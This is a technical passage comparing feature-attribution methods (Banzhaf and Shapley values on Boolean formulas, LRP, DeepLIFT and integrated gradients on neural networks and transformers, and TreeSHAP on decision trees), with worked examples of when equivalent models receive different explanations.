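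The alarm that also needs power, x ∧ ¬y ∧ p, has two unnegated variables and one negated one. The formula gives 1/6 to the door, 1/6 to the power and −1/3 to the switch, the same values as averaging over all six orders.

For the long version of x, the three cubes give x a score of 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 1, y a score of 1/2 − 1/3 − 1/6 = 0, and z a score of 1/6 − 1/6 = 0. The individual contributions differ from the Banzhaf ones (1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 for x), but the totals are the same here because the function is just x.

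### Fixing the form instead of the rule

You can keep the undivided heuristic by applying it only to formulas in a canonical form, which is a way of writing functions that gives each function exactly one formula. The heuristic then cannot give two answers for the same function.

The polynomial without negations is canonical, by Shapley's basis argument, and for the alarm it is form B. On this polynomial, the weight-difference heuristic equals leave-one-out with everything on as the input and everything off as the baseline. When all the variables are on, every term is true, so the output is the sum of all the weights. Switching i off makes exactly the terms that contain i false, so the output falls by their total weight. That total is the heuristic's score for i, because no term contains a negation. In form B the scores are 0 for x and −1 for y, because when the door is open and the alarm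 is switched off, shutting the door changes nothing, while switching the alarm back on makes it sound.

But there are other canonical forms. One has a separate cube, containing every variable, for each setting of the variables at which the output is not 0. For the alarm, this is form A. Every cube in this form has length n, so the missing divisor is the same for all of them and the heuristic gives the Banzhaf values multiplied by 2ⁿ⁻¹. More generally, the heuristic ranks variables as the Banzhaf value does whenever all the cubes are equally long. A third canonical form uses only negated literals. For the alarm it is ¬y − (¬x ∧ ¬y). With this form, the heuristic measures the effect of switching on one variable while all the others are off.

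| Form of the alarm | Score of x | Score of y | What the score equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| x − xy | 0 | −1 | leave-one-out, starting from everything on |
| x ∧ ¬y | 1 | −1 | twice the Banzhaf value |
| ¬y − (¬x ∧ ¬y) | 1 | 0 | switching on one variable, starting from everything off |

All three pairs of scores correctly measure properties of the function. But when the heuristic is applied to an arbitrary formula, which property the scores measure depends on how the formula happens to be written, and for most formulas the scores mix several properties and measure none of them.

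Form A is canonical only for a fixed list of variables. Adding a dummy variable to the list splits every cube in two and doubles the heuristic's scores for x and y, although their ranking stays the same. The polynomial without negations doesn't have this problem, because dummy variables never appear in it.

Replacing each negated literal ¬y with 1 − y and multiplying out turns any formula into its polynomial. For example, x ∧ ¬y ∧ ¬z becomes x − xy − xz + xyz. Wettenstein and colleagues give a rule that finds the coefficients without algebra. A cube contributes to the term for a set of variables only if the set includes all the cube's unnegated variables and nothing from outside the cube. The contribution is w if the set includes an even number of the cube's negated variables, and −w if the number is odd. They use these coefficients to measure interactions between features. In form B, the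 −1 in front of xy means that the door and the switch together produce 1 less than the sum of their separate effects.

Multiplying out can make a formula much longer. A cube with 20 negated literals turns into 2²⁰ terms, just over a million. But leave-one-out can be computed without converting the formula. A cube affects leave-one-out for i only if switching i off, with everything else on, changes whether the cube is true. So it contributes +w for i if it contains i and has no negated literals, −w if ¬i is its only negated literal, and 0 otherwise. On form A, this gives 0 for x and −1 for y.

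Wettenstein and colleagues use the mirror image of this rule for partial dependence, the model's average prediction when one feature has a chosen value for everybody in a dataset. In terms of cubes, this is the output with i on and everything else off. It is function-based, but it fails the dummy requirement. In their example, the cube 3(¬x₂) is true when only x₅ is on, so x₅ gets a value of 3 without appearing in the cube. A score can therefore be invariant without meeting the dummy requirement. They correct the score by subtracting the average prediction, which is the output with everything off, so the value of x₅ becomes 3 − 3 = 0.

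### The Jeroslow-Wang rule

The two-sided Jeroslow-Wang value, which adds 1/2ⁿ for each group of n literals containing a variable, is also a length-discounted score, though SAT solvers do not use it to explain anything. Hooker and Vinay (1995), in *Branching Rules for Satisfiability*, developed this version while investigating why an earlier, one-sided rule did so well at choosing which variable a solver should set next. Their experiments contradicted the usual explanation, that the rule picks the setting most likely to lead to a solution. They proposed instead that a good rule picks the variable that will simplify the remaining problem most.

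One study tested nine rules on 152 problems. Its "first order" rule estimated how likely a solution was from the difference between the discounted totals for a literal and its negation. On one set of 48 problems, the solver took an average of 11.63 seconds with the difference, 0.39 seconds with the sum, and 23.44 seconds when choosing at random. A variable that appears equally often negated and unnegated has a difference of 0, even if setting it would simplify a hundred groups at once.

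That difference is also a Banzhaf value, up to a constant factor. A solver works with clauses, which join literals with "or". Nadel and Wettenstein show that their formulas work for weighted sums of clauses too, because a clause is true exactly when a certain cube is false. For example, 3(x₁ ∨ ¬x₃) equals 3 − 3(¬x₁ ∧ x₃). The weight changes sign and each literal is negated, and the two changes cancel. Twice Hooker and Vinay's difference is therefore the Banzhaf value of a variable for the number of true clauses. It is not the Banzhaf value for whether all the clauses are true, which is the condition the solver has to satisfy. Two sets of clauses can have exactly the same solutions and still differ in how many clauses are true at the other settings.

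Similarly, doubling the two-sided value gives the influence of x if every two cubes joined by "or" contradict each other on some variable other than x, as the theorem of Harder and colleagues requires. Once all the variables except x are fixed, these contradictions leave at most one cube that can still be true. If that cube contains x or ¬x, then x decides the output, and otherwise it doesn't. A cube with n literals, one of them x or ¬x, can still be true in 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of the settings of the other variables. Adding these shares gives the influence of x, and each share is twice the 1/2ⁿ that the rule counts.

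Harder and colleagues illustrate this with (x ∧ y ∧ z) ∨ (y ∧ ¬z), whose two cubes contradict each other on z and so are never both true. The variable x appears in one cube of three literals, so its value is 1/8, and doubling gives 1/4. This is correct, since flipping x matters only when y and z are both on. But the formula has a shorter equivalent, (x ∧ y) ∨ (y ∧ ¬z), where x appears in a cube of two literals and gets 1/2. Both cubes in the shorter formula are true when x and y are on and z is off, and the heuristic counts that setting twice instead of once.

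| Form | Twice the value of x | Twice the value of y | Twice the value of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x ∧ y ∧ z) ∨ (y ∧ ¬z) | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| (x ∧ y) ∨ (¬x ∧ y ∧ ¬z) | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| (x ∧ y) ∨ (y ∧ ¬z) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Influence | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The heuristic gives the wrong answer for z on the first form because z is the only variable on which that form's cubes contradict each other. On the second form, it gives the right answer for z but the wrong one for x, for the same reason. Harder and colleagues prove that every function has a suitable form for any one variable. For x, this form is built by writing a full-length cube for each setting at which the function is true, then merging any two cubes that differ only in x. For this function, the result is the first form.

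No single form of this function satisfies the theorem's condition for all three variables. The function is true when (x, y, z) is (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 0). The first two settings differ only in z, so if they were in different cubes, those cubes could contradict each other only on z. The two settings must therefore share a cube. Likewise, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0) must share a cube because they differ only in x. But a cube that covers all three settings contains neither x nor z, so it also covers (0, 1, 1), where the function is false. An analyst who uses this theorem to find every variable's influence therefore needs more than one form of the formula.

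A SAT solver has to simplify the particular formula it is given, so none of this is a defect there. Solver designers can also drop the factor of 2. *On the van der Waerden numbers w(2;3,t)* (2011) describes a solver whose first version used the two-sided rule and whose later version replaced the powers of 1/2 with other positive weights for clauses of different lengths. Changing the weights can make the search faster, but the link to influence depends on the powers of 1/2.

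### Weights in a vote

A formula can also mislead without any cubes. Suppose a company has three shareholders, a, b and c, who hold 49, 49 and 2 per cent of the shares, and a proposal passes with at least 51 per cent. Write each variable as 1 for a yes vote and 0 for a no vote. The rule is

49a + 49b + 2c ≥ 51

Any two shareholders can pass a proposal, since 49 + 2 = 51, and nobody can pass one alone. The rule is therefore equivalent to a + b + c ≥ 2, where the weights are equal. Judging by the original weights, a and b would be about 25 times as powerful as c, but each shareholder has a Shapley value of 1/3, and a Banzhaf value and influence of 1/2.

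This does not depend on the choice of score. Harder and colleagues prove that if swapping variables never changes a function, every importance value that meets their five conditions scores those variables equally. They also prove that in a rule of this kind, a variable with a larger weight (ignoring its sign) never scores lower than one with a smaller weight. So the weights 49 and 2 show that c is no more important than a, but not that it is less important.

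The gap between the weights is a poor guide to the gap in power. If the company raises the threshold from 51 to 52 per cent, a and b must both vote yes for a motion to pass, and c becomes a dummy. The weights stay the same, but c's influence drops from 1/2 to 0.

The weights would be the right scores if the output were the percentage of shares voting yes, 49a + 49b + 2c, because switching on c would always add 2 and switching on a would always add 49. But the result depends on whether that total passes a threshold, so the weights don't measure what each vote contributes to it. Similarly, when a bank adds up points for an applicant and approves the loan above some cut-off, the points measure how much each answer adds to the total, not how often it changes the decision.

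## Which attribution methods for neural networks depend on how the network is built?

Attribution methods that pass scores backward through a neural network's layers by their own rules usually depend on how the network is built. The best-known examples are layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP, 2015) and DeepLIFT (2016). Gradients don't have this dependence because they follow the chain rule.

A neural network repeats a calculation like the shareholders' vote many times. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU to the total. The result, called the unit's activation, becomes an input to the next layer.

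### How LRP and DeepLIFT pass scores backward

LRP starts by giving the output unit a "relevance" equal to its own value. It then divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

relevance passed from unit k to unit j = (activation of j × weight from j to k) / (total of k) × relevance of k

Suppose a unit has a relevance of 5 and a total of 10, with 6 from unit p and 4 from unit q. LRP passes 3 to p and 2 to q. Each unit adds up what it receives from the layer above, and this repeats down to the inputs. The usual version, ε-LRP, adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If no relevance is lost, every layer has the same total relevance, a property called conservation. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes LRP as a family of such rules and advises users to justify the one they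 choose for each layer.

DeepLIFT applies a similar idea to changes from a baseline. It runs the network on the baseline and on the actual input, and records every unit's total and activation both times. If a ReLU unit's total moved from z₀ to z, DeepLIFT's "Rescale" rule replaces the slope of ReLU with the ratio

[ReLU(z) − ReLU(z₀)] / (z − z₀)

An input's score is its change multiplied by the weights and ratios along each path to the output, summed over all the paths.

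The ratio solves a problem with slopes. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 but levels off at x = 1, so its slope at 2 is 0. Gradient × input, which multiplies each input by the slope, therefore gives x no credit. DeepLIFT instead compares the values at the baseline and the input. Between them, 1 − x falls from 1 to −1 and its ReLU falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 1/2. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, and x gets 2 × 1/2 = 1.

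*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) showed that both methods apply the chain rule but replace the derivative of each nonlinear function. DeepLIFT replaces it with the ratio above, and ε-LRP replaces it with the function's output divided by its input. A programmer can therefore implement either method in standard software by overriding the derivative of the activation function.

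### Why the substitution breaks the chain rule

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that DeepLIFT and LRP depend on implementation because the chain rule does not hold in general for finite differences. They are right, but the inequality they print to express this is an equality whenever no denominator is zero. Suppose x rises by 2, which raises an intermediate quantity h by 4, which raises the output by 12. The product of the two ratios, 4/2 and 12/4, equals the overall ratio, 12/2, because the change in h cancels.

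The problem arises when a nonlinear unit combines several inputs, because they all get the same ratio, which depends on how far they together moved the unit's total from its baseline value. If a rewrite moves a constant from one unit to another, the ratios change even though the network's output doesn't. Slopes at the actual input avoid this problem because they don't depend on each unit's baseline value.

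The appendix to the integrated gradients paper has an example with two networks:

- Network F: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- Network G: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

If x₁ is at least 1, the outer ReLU receives x₁ − 1 − ReLU(x₂) in both networks. If x₁ is less than 1, it receives zero or a negative number in both, so the output is 0. The networks are therefore functionally equivalent. At the input (3, 1) they output 1, and at the baseline (0, 0) they output 0.

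On the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the output stays at 0 for the first half and then has slopes of 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Integrated gradients therefore gives 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and −1 × 1/2 = −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT gives different scores:

| Step | Network F | Network G |
|---|---|---|
| Total of the ReLU that receives x₁ | 0 to 3, ratio 1 | −1 to 2, ratio 2/3 |
| Total of the ReLU that receives x₂ | 0 to 1, ratio 1 | 0 to 1, ratio 1 |
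| Total of the outer ReLU | −1 to 1, ratio 1/2 | 0 to 1, ratio 1 |
| Score of x₁ | 3 × 1 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 |
| Score of x₂ | −1 × 1 × 1/2 = −0.5 | −1 × 1 × 1 = −1 |

In network F, the constant −1 is in the outer unit, where it halves the scores of both inputs. In network G, it is in a unit that receives only x₁, so it reduces only the score of x₁.

### Does LRP fail the same test?

Sundararajan and colleagues list the same scores for LRP as for DeepLIFT: (1.5, −0.5) for network F and (2, −1) for network G. Those scores are correct only if LRP gives no relevance to biases. In network F, the outer unit adds 3 from x₁, −1 from x₂ and −1 from the bias, for a total of 1. If the bias gets no relevance, LRP divides the output's relevance of 1 between x₁ and x₂ in the proportion 3 to −1, which gives 1.5 and −0.5. In network G, the outer unit receives 2 and −1, and the unit that x₁ feeds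 passes its whole relevance of 2 to x₁.

But Ancona and colleagues use the definition of ε-LRP from the original 2015 paper, which assigns part of the relevance to the bias. In network F, x₁ then gets 3, x₂ gets −1 and the bias gets −1. In network G, the unit that x₁ feeds has a relevance of 2 and a total of 3 − 1 = 2, so x₁ again gets 3 and the bias gets −1. The scores are (3, −1) for both networks, so they are no longer a counterexample.

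Ancona and colleagues prove that on networks whose only nonlinear function is ReLU, this version of ε-LRP equals gradient × input, because ReLU's output divided by its input is the same as its slope. Equivalent ReLU networks therefore get the same scores wherever the gradient exists. But the inputs' scores now add up to 2, although the output is 1. So on ReLU networks with biases, ε-LRP scores can add up to the output or be independent of where the biases are, but generally not both.

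Ancona and colleagues show that ε-LRP, gradient × input and DeepLIFT with a zero baseline give the same attributions on ReLU networks without biases. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives these attributions, because multiplying every input of such a network by the same positive number doesn't change its gradients.

DeepLIFT's dependence on structure may also matter less in practice than the counterexample suggests. Ancona and colleagues compared methods on several image and text classifiers and found that DeepLIFT's scores correlated very highly with those of integrated gradients, which take longer to compute. The exception was a network that multiplies its internal signals together. They point out that DeepLIFT's scores for ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂) do not add up to the change in output. At (3, 1), using the ordinary derivative for the multiplication gives each input a score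 of 2, so the scores total 4 while the output is only 2.

Two older methods, deconvolution networks and guided backpropagation, change the gradient calculation differently, by blocking any negative signal that reaches a ReLU during the backward pass. Guided backpropagation also blocks signals at ReLUs that are switched off. In network F, the ReLU that receives x₂ always gets a negative signal, so x₂ scores 0 even where raising it lowers the output.

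*Gradients of Counterfactuals* reports that both methods also give equivalent networks different scores. For example, guided backpropagation on ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (3, 1) gives x₂ a score of −1. If we replace x₂ with the equal expression ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), the method blocks the gradient at both new ReLUs and gives x₂ a score of 0.

### A product with brackets

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, multiply signals together in their attention layers. These layers compare "queries" with "keys" to produce a weight for each word, then use the weights to average the words' "values". The queries, keys and values all depend on the input, so LRP needs a rule for dividing relevance between two things that are multiplied. AttnLRP, a version of LRP published in 2024, splits the relevance equally between them.

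You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, showed with simple arithmetic that this rule depends on the order of multiplication. Take 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, where the three numbers are the inputs:

- (2 × 3) × 4: the number 4 gets 12, and the bracket gets 12, which 2 and 3 split. The scores are 6, 6 and 12.
- 2 × (3 × 4): the number 2 gets 12, and 3 and 4 split the other 12. The scores are 12, 6 and 6.

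Moving the brackets doesn't change the product, but here it changes which input gets twice as much attribution as each of the others. Multiplying 2 by 4 first would give attributions of 6, 12 and 6.

Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives 8 to each number. At a fraction t of the way along the line from the baseline to the inputs, the slope for the first input is 3t × 4t = 12t². This slope averages 4 along the line, so the first input gets 2 × 4 = 8. The same calculation gives 8 for the others. Each number's score of 8 is also the average of its scores from the three possible bracketings. Leave-one-out gives 24 to each number, since setting any one of them to zero removes the whole product.

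CP-LRP, an earlier version for transformers, avoids splitting relevance by treating the attention weights as constants and passing all the relevance to the values. It still isn't invariant, because if the network computes xy with x as the weight, y gets all the relevance, but rewriting the product as yx with y as the weight gives it all to x.

### The experiments on transformers

To test AttnLRP on a trained model, You and colleagues built two small attention networks that classify images of handwritten digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. They left out softmax, the function that normally turns the comparisons of queries and keys into positive weights that add up to 1. Without it, the product of queries, keys and values can be bracketed either way. The two networks had the same weights and accuracy, about 85 per cent, and differed only in where the brackets were placed.

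Leave-one-out and integrated gradients each gave identical scores for the two networks. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79. Their correlation with leave-one-out scores, which You and colleagues used as the standard of importance, was 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other.

Invariance did not guarantee agreement with that standard either, since integrated gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out. (Part of this could come from the way the study rescaled each set of scores to add up to 1, which reverses every sign if the original total was negative.)

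The second experiment used BERT, a 12-layer language model, on film reviews from SST, which has single sentences, and IMDB, which has longer texts. It tested how well each method predicts the effect of masking one word. It couldn't test invariance by moving brackets, because softmax stayed in place. The table also shows a removal score, which measures how much better the prediction holds up when the words ranked least relevant are removed first than when those ranked most relevant are. Higher is better in every column.

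| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: removal score | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

You et al. blame two of AttnLRP's rules, the equal split for products and the rule for softmax. The digit experiment tested the equal split directly. The softmax rule relies on slopes at the actual input. When several words have large and similar comparison values, those slopes poorly predict the effect of removing one of the words.

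The evidence against the softmax rule is weaker. CP-LRP skips softmax, but it also skips the split between weights and values, so its advantage on SST could come from either change. On IMDB it has almost no advantage in correlation.

You et al. also switched from AttnLRP to CP-LRP in only some layers, and concluded that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers. On SST, switching layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly more than switching all twelve did. On IMDB, however, switching only the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20.

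The removal scores also give reason to doubt leave-one-out as a standard. Both versions of LRP scored higher than leave-one-out on both collections, and about twice as high on IMDB. Leave-one-out can miss words that repeat each other's message because it removes only one at a time, so a low correlation with it doesn't prove that an explanation is bad. The 0.79 between two networks with the same function is stronger evidence of a problem, because it doesn't depend on an outside standard of importance.

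### Methods that ignore later layers

Some propagation rules also have the opposite fault of giving nearly the same explanation to networks that compute different functions. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) tested eight methods that replace the gradient with other rules, including LRP, DeepLIFT, guided backpropagation and deconvolution. For all except DeepLIFT, the explanations did not depend on the parameters of the later layers. Those layers turn detected features into a decision, so an explanation that leaves them out can hardly explain the decision.

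The cause is repeated averaging. Some LRP rules pass relevance only along positive contributions, so every step multiplies the scores by a matrix of positive numbers. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 2/3 of its relevance to the unit directly below and 1/3 to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left, the left unit has 2/3 after one step, 5/9 after two and about 0.502 after five. If it all starts on the right, the left unit has about 0.498 after five steps. The scores are then almost the same whichever output they were supposed to explain.

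*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) adds that programs usually rescale the scores before displaying them as an image, which removes the only remaining difference, their overall size. The image then stays the same when a user asks about a different class. This argument doesn't apply to ε-LRP on ReLU networks, because there ε-LRP equals gradient × input and keeps negative contributions. *When Explanations Lie* reports that the criticism also doesn't apply to methods that use the true gradient or treat the model as a black box.

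Testing for implementation invariance can't reveal this fault, because a method that gave every pixel the same score for every network would be invariant but useless.

Positive-only rules are not invariant either. If inputs can't be negative, as with pixel brightness, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂) equals x₁. At (3, 1) the output is 3, and a positive-only rule sends all of it to the unit holding x₁ + x₂, which passes 2.25 to x₁ and 0.75 to x₂. So x₂ gets a quarter of the credit, although it is a dummy variable.

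*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a more charitable reading. It accepts that randomizing a network's weights can change its decisions drastically while leaving the pictures nearly identical, and proposes that the pictures represent the input information used in the decision. That could still be useful to know, but it is not an attribution because it does not score the inputs.

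### The case for propagation rules

The people who developed these rules had reasons for not simply using the gradient. Montavon and colleagues created Deep Taylor Decomposition, a theory that researchers have used to justify LRP. It starts from the idea of comparing an input with a nearby "root point" where the output is different, and multiplying the slopes by the differences between the two. Sixt and Landgraf collect the reasons that Montavon and colleagues gave in 2017 and 2019 for not doing this to a whole network at once:

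- Tiny changes to an input can change a network's output a great deal, so the nearest root point may look identical to the input and explain nothing.
- Finding a suitable root point can be a hard search problem.
- A deep network's output may be accurate even though "the gradient of the function is noisy".

Their solution was to make the comparison one layer at a time, where the functions are simpler, and pass the results backward.

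Redistribution resists some of this noise. A gradient multiplies weights across layers, so it can become very large. A positive-only rule passes on shares that add up to 1, so the total relevance can't grow, however large the weights are. But the repeated sharing that makes these rules stable also makes them insensitive to the later layers.

Supporters of LRP also cite its speed. It needs one forward pass and one backward pass, whereas leave-one-out needs a run for every input and integrated gradients typically needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors* notes that modified backpropagation methods such as LRP have also helped to detect spurious correlations, where a model relies on something that merely happens to accompany the right answer.

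Sixt and Landgraf reply that working layer by layer doesn't give LRP the firm foundation its supporters claim. A ReLU network divides its input space into many small regions, and its slopes are constant within each one. Taylor's theorem, which the decomposition relies on, requires the root point to lie in the same region as the input. In a small network they tested, many root points did not. They also proved that if the root points stay fixed as the input varies slightly, the result takes much the same form as gradient × input. If the root points may vary with the input, the theory can justify any explanation.

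*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) tries to give relevance propagation a foundation by treating relevance as a flow through the network. It shows that, once the user has chosen a reference pattern of flow, only one flow that conserves relevance fits it exactly. This replaces a rule of thumb with a definition. But the flow runs through the network's active units and connections, so two networks that compute the same function can still get different attributions.

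Users can also standardize the network before applying the rules, much as they can convert a Boolean formula to a canonical form. You et al. describe how researchers did this for batch normalization, a step that rescales signals inside many image classifiers. Merging this step into the preceding layer doesn't change the network's outputs, and it stops LRP's scores from depending on whether the two were separate. You et al. suggest treating a whole attention block as a single step in the same way, but nobody has yet shown that this works.

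### Which methods pass

The table assumes that both networks are explained at the same input, with the same baseline where the method uses one.

| Method | Same scores for equivalent networks? | Reason or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, Shapley value | Yes | Uses only outputs |
| Gradient, gradient × input | Yes | Software can break this at kinks |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Software can break this if the line runs along a kink |
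| ε-LRP, biases take a share | Only on ReLU networks | Equals gradient × input there |
| ε-LRP, biases take nothing | No | (1.5, −0.5) and (2, −1) for networks F and G |
| Positive-only LRP | No | Can credit a dummy variable, and largely ignores later layers |
| AttnLRP | No | Scores for a product depend on the brackets |
| CP-LRP | No | Scores depend on which factor is the attention weight |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | No | Passes on ReLU networks without biases if the baseline is zero |
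| Guided backpropagation, deconvolution | No | Scores depend on where the ReLUs are |

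## How can two decision trees that compute the same function get different explanations?

Two decision trees that compute the same function can get different explanations if the explanation method uses the training counts stored in the trees. A trained tree usually stores how many training examples took each branch. A tree that splits on x₁ first stores different counts from one that splits on x₂ first, even if both were trained on the same data and always give the same output.

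The best-known explanations of tree models are SHAP values, which are Shapley values for a single prediction. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, a fast way to compute SHAP values for single trees and ensembles, which add up the outputs of many trees. TreeSHAP now has two versions. The interventional version is function-based, and the path-dependent version is structure-based.

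### How SHAP fills in an absent feature

SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the model's average output among the features. As before, v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are "present", meaning that they keep their actual values. The two versions of TreeSHAP differ in how they fill in the other, "absent" features.

Interventional TreeSHAP computes the marginal Shapley values that Sarpong and Commey describe. It fills in the absent features with values from each row of a background dataset and averages the model's outputs.

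Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no background dataset. It starts at the top of the tree, called the root, and works down:

- At a split on a present feature, it follows the branch that the input takes.
- At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of training examples that took it.
- At a leaf, it returns the leaf's output.

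### One function, two trees

Take the function x₁ ∧ x₂. Suppose both features are on in 40 per cent of the training data, both are off in another 40 per cent, and each of the two mixed cases makes up 10 per cent. The average output is then 0.4. For the input (1, 1) the output is 1, so the two scores must add up to 0.6.

Tree A splits on x₁ first. If x₁ is off, it outputs 0, and if x₁ is on, it splits on x₂. Tree B does the same with the features swapped. The path-dependent values for tree A are:

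- **Neither feature present.** Half of the examples have x₁ on, and 80 per cent of those also have x₂ on, so v = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.
- **Only x₁ present.** The method follows the branch where x₁ is on. At the x₂ split, 80 per cent of the examples go to the leaf with output 1, so v = 0.8.
- **Only x₂ present.** The x₁ split sends half of the weight each way. The branch where x₁ is off gives 0. The other branch gives 1, because x₂ is present and on. So v = 0.5.
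- **Both present.** v = 1.

If x₁ is added first, it raises the value by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and if it is added second, by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Its score is the average, 0.45. x₂ raises the value by 0.1 if added first and 0.2 if added second, so its score is 0.15. In tree B the scores are swapped, so x₁ gets 0.15 and x₂ gets 0.45.

With the training data as background, the interventional version sets x₁ to 1 in every row when only x₁ is present. The output is then 1 in the half of rows where x₂ is 1, so v = 0.5. The value for x₂ alone is also 0.5. Each feature therefore adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second.

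| Method | v(neither) | v(x₁) | v(x₂) | v(both) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, tree B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A reader of tree A's explanation would conclude that x₁ mattered three times as much as x₂, and a reader of tree B's explanation would conclude the opposite. As with the kinks, checking that the scores add up would not reveal the problem. Using Banzhaf values would not help either, because v already differs between the trees.

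### What the path-dependent method was meant to approximate

Lundberg and colleagues designed the 2018 algorithm to estimate a conditional expectation, which is the model's average output among cases that share the present features' values. The average output is 0.8 both among the examples with x₁ on and among those with x₂ on. Shapley values based on these averages would be 0.3 for each feature, whichever tree computed the function.

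On tree A, the path-dependent method gets the right conditional value for x₁ but not for x₂, because a present feature affects the weights only at splits below its own. The branch where x₁ is on leads to a split whose counts include only examples with x₁ on, so the weights there are correct. But x₂ being on should also change the weights at the x₁ split above it, from 50 per cent to 80 per cent, and the counts there still include every example. The method therefore gives x₂ alone a value of 0.5, which is the interventional value. It mixes two definitions of v, and the order of the splits determines which definition applies to each feature.

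Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022) call this the "path dependency issue" in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*. They address it by training a small model at each split to predict, from the present features, which branch an example will take. At the top of tree A, such a model could learn that 80 per cent of examples with x₂ on also have x₁ on. They apply this method to a surrogate, a simpler tree fitted to the original model's outputs.

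The problem disappears if the features are independent in the training data. If x₁ and x₂ were each on half the time, independently, both trees would give both features 0.375, and so would the interventional method. This helps explain an early claim about TreeSHAP, in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), that SHAP values stay consistent "even when the order in which features appear in the tree changes". The paper's example assumed equal numbers of examples in all four leaves of a two-feature tree, which makes the features independent.

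Li, Yu and Low (2026) still use the path-dependent version in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, as a "convenient approximation" of the conditional distribution, because the interventional version runs the model on unrealistic combinations of features. But the path-dependent version also gives such combinations too much weight. On tree A with only x₂ present, it gives half of the weight to cases with x₁ off, although these make up only a fifth of the examples with x₂ on.

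The interventional calculation needs the share of all examples with x₂ on, which tree A does not store because it splits on x₂ only when x₁ is on. Adding an x₂ split to the other branch, with output 0 on both sides, would supply the missing counts without changing the function. Trees that use the same split everywhere on a level are called oblivious, and the CatBoost library builds them by default. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) derives a formula that computes interventional values for such trees from their stored counts. Like Nadel and Wettenstein's formulas for cubes, it uses the model's internals but is still function-based.

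### Two published examples

Filom and colleagues also constructed two equivalent trees, either of which a training algorithm could have produced almost equally well. The features, X₁ and X₂, range from −1 to 1. The output is 2.03 if X₂ is negative. If X₂ is positive, the output is 1 when X₁ is negative and 2 when X₁ is positive. One tree splits on X₂ first and then on X₁ only where X₂ is positive. The other splits on X₁ first and then on X₂ in both branches.

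The shares of the data are 33 per cent with both features negative, 39 per cent with both positive, 27 per cent with only X₁ negative and 1 per cent with only X₂ negative. The average output is about 1.74, and the 27 per cent group gets an output of 1. For that group, the scores work out as follows:

| Method | Score of X₁ | Score of X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, X₂ at the root | −0.490 | −0.250 |
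| Path-dependent, X₁ at the root | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

The feature that lowers the prediction most is X₁ in one tree and X₂ in the other. This matters in lending because US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision, as Filom and colleagues point out.

A slightly different sample of training data could change which of the two trees training produces. Training algorithms usually choose the split that leaves the least variance in the outcome, and the variance left after the first split is about 0.160 for one tree and 0.158 for the other. Filom and colleagues chose their example's numbers so that neither tree could be dismissed as one that training would reject.

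In another example, changing the order of the splits changes the sign of a score. In *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025) use a function that outputs 10 when two features are both low or both high, and −5 when they differ. Both are low in 20 per cent of the data, both are high in 60 per cent, and each mixed case accounts for 10 per cent. The average output is 7, so when both features are low, the scores divide a difference of 3 points between them.

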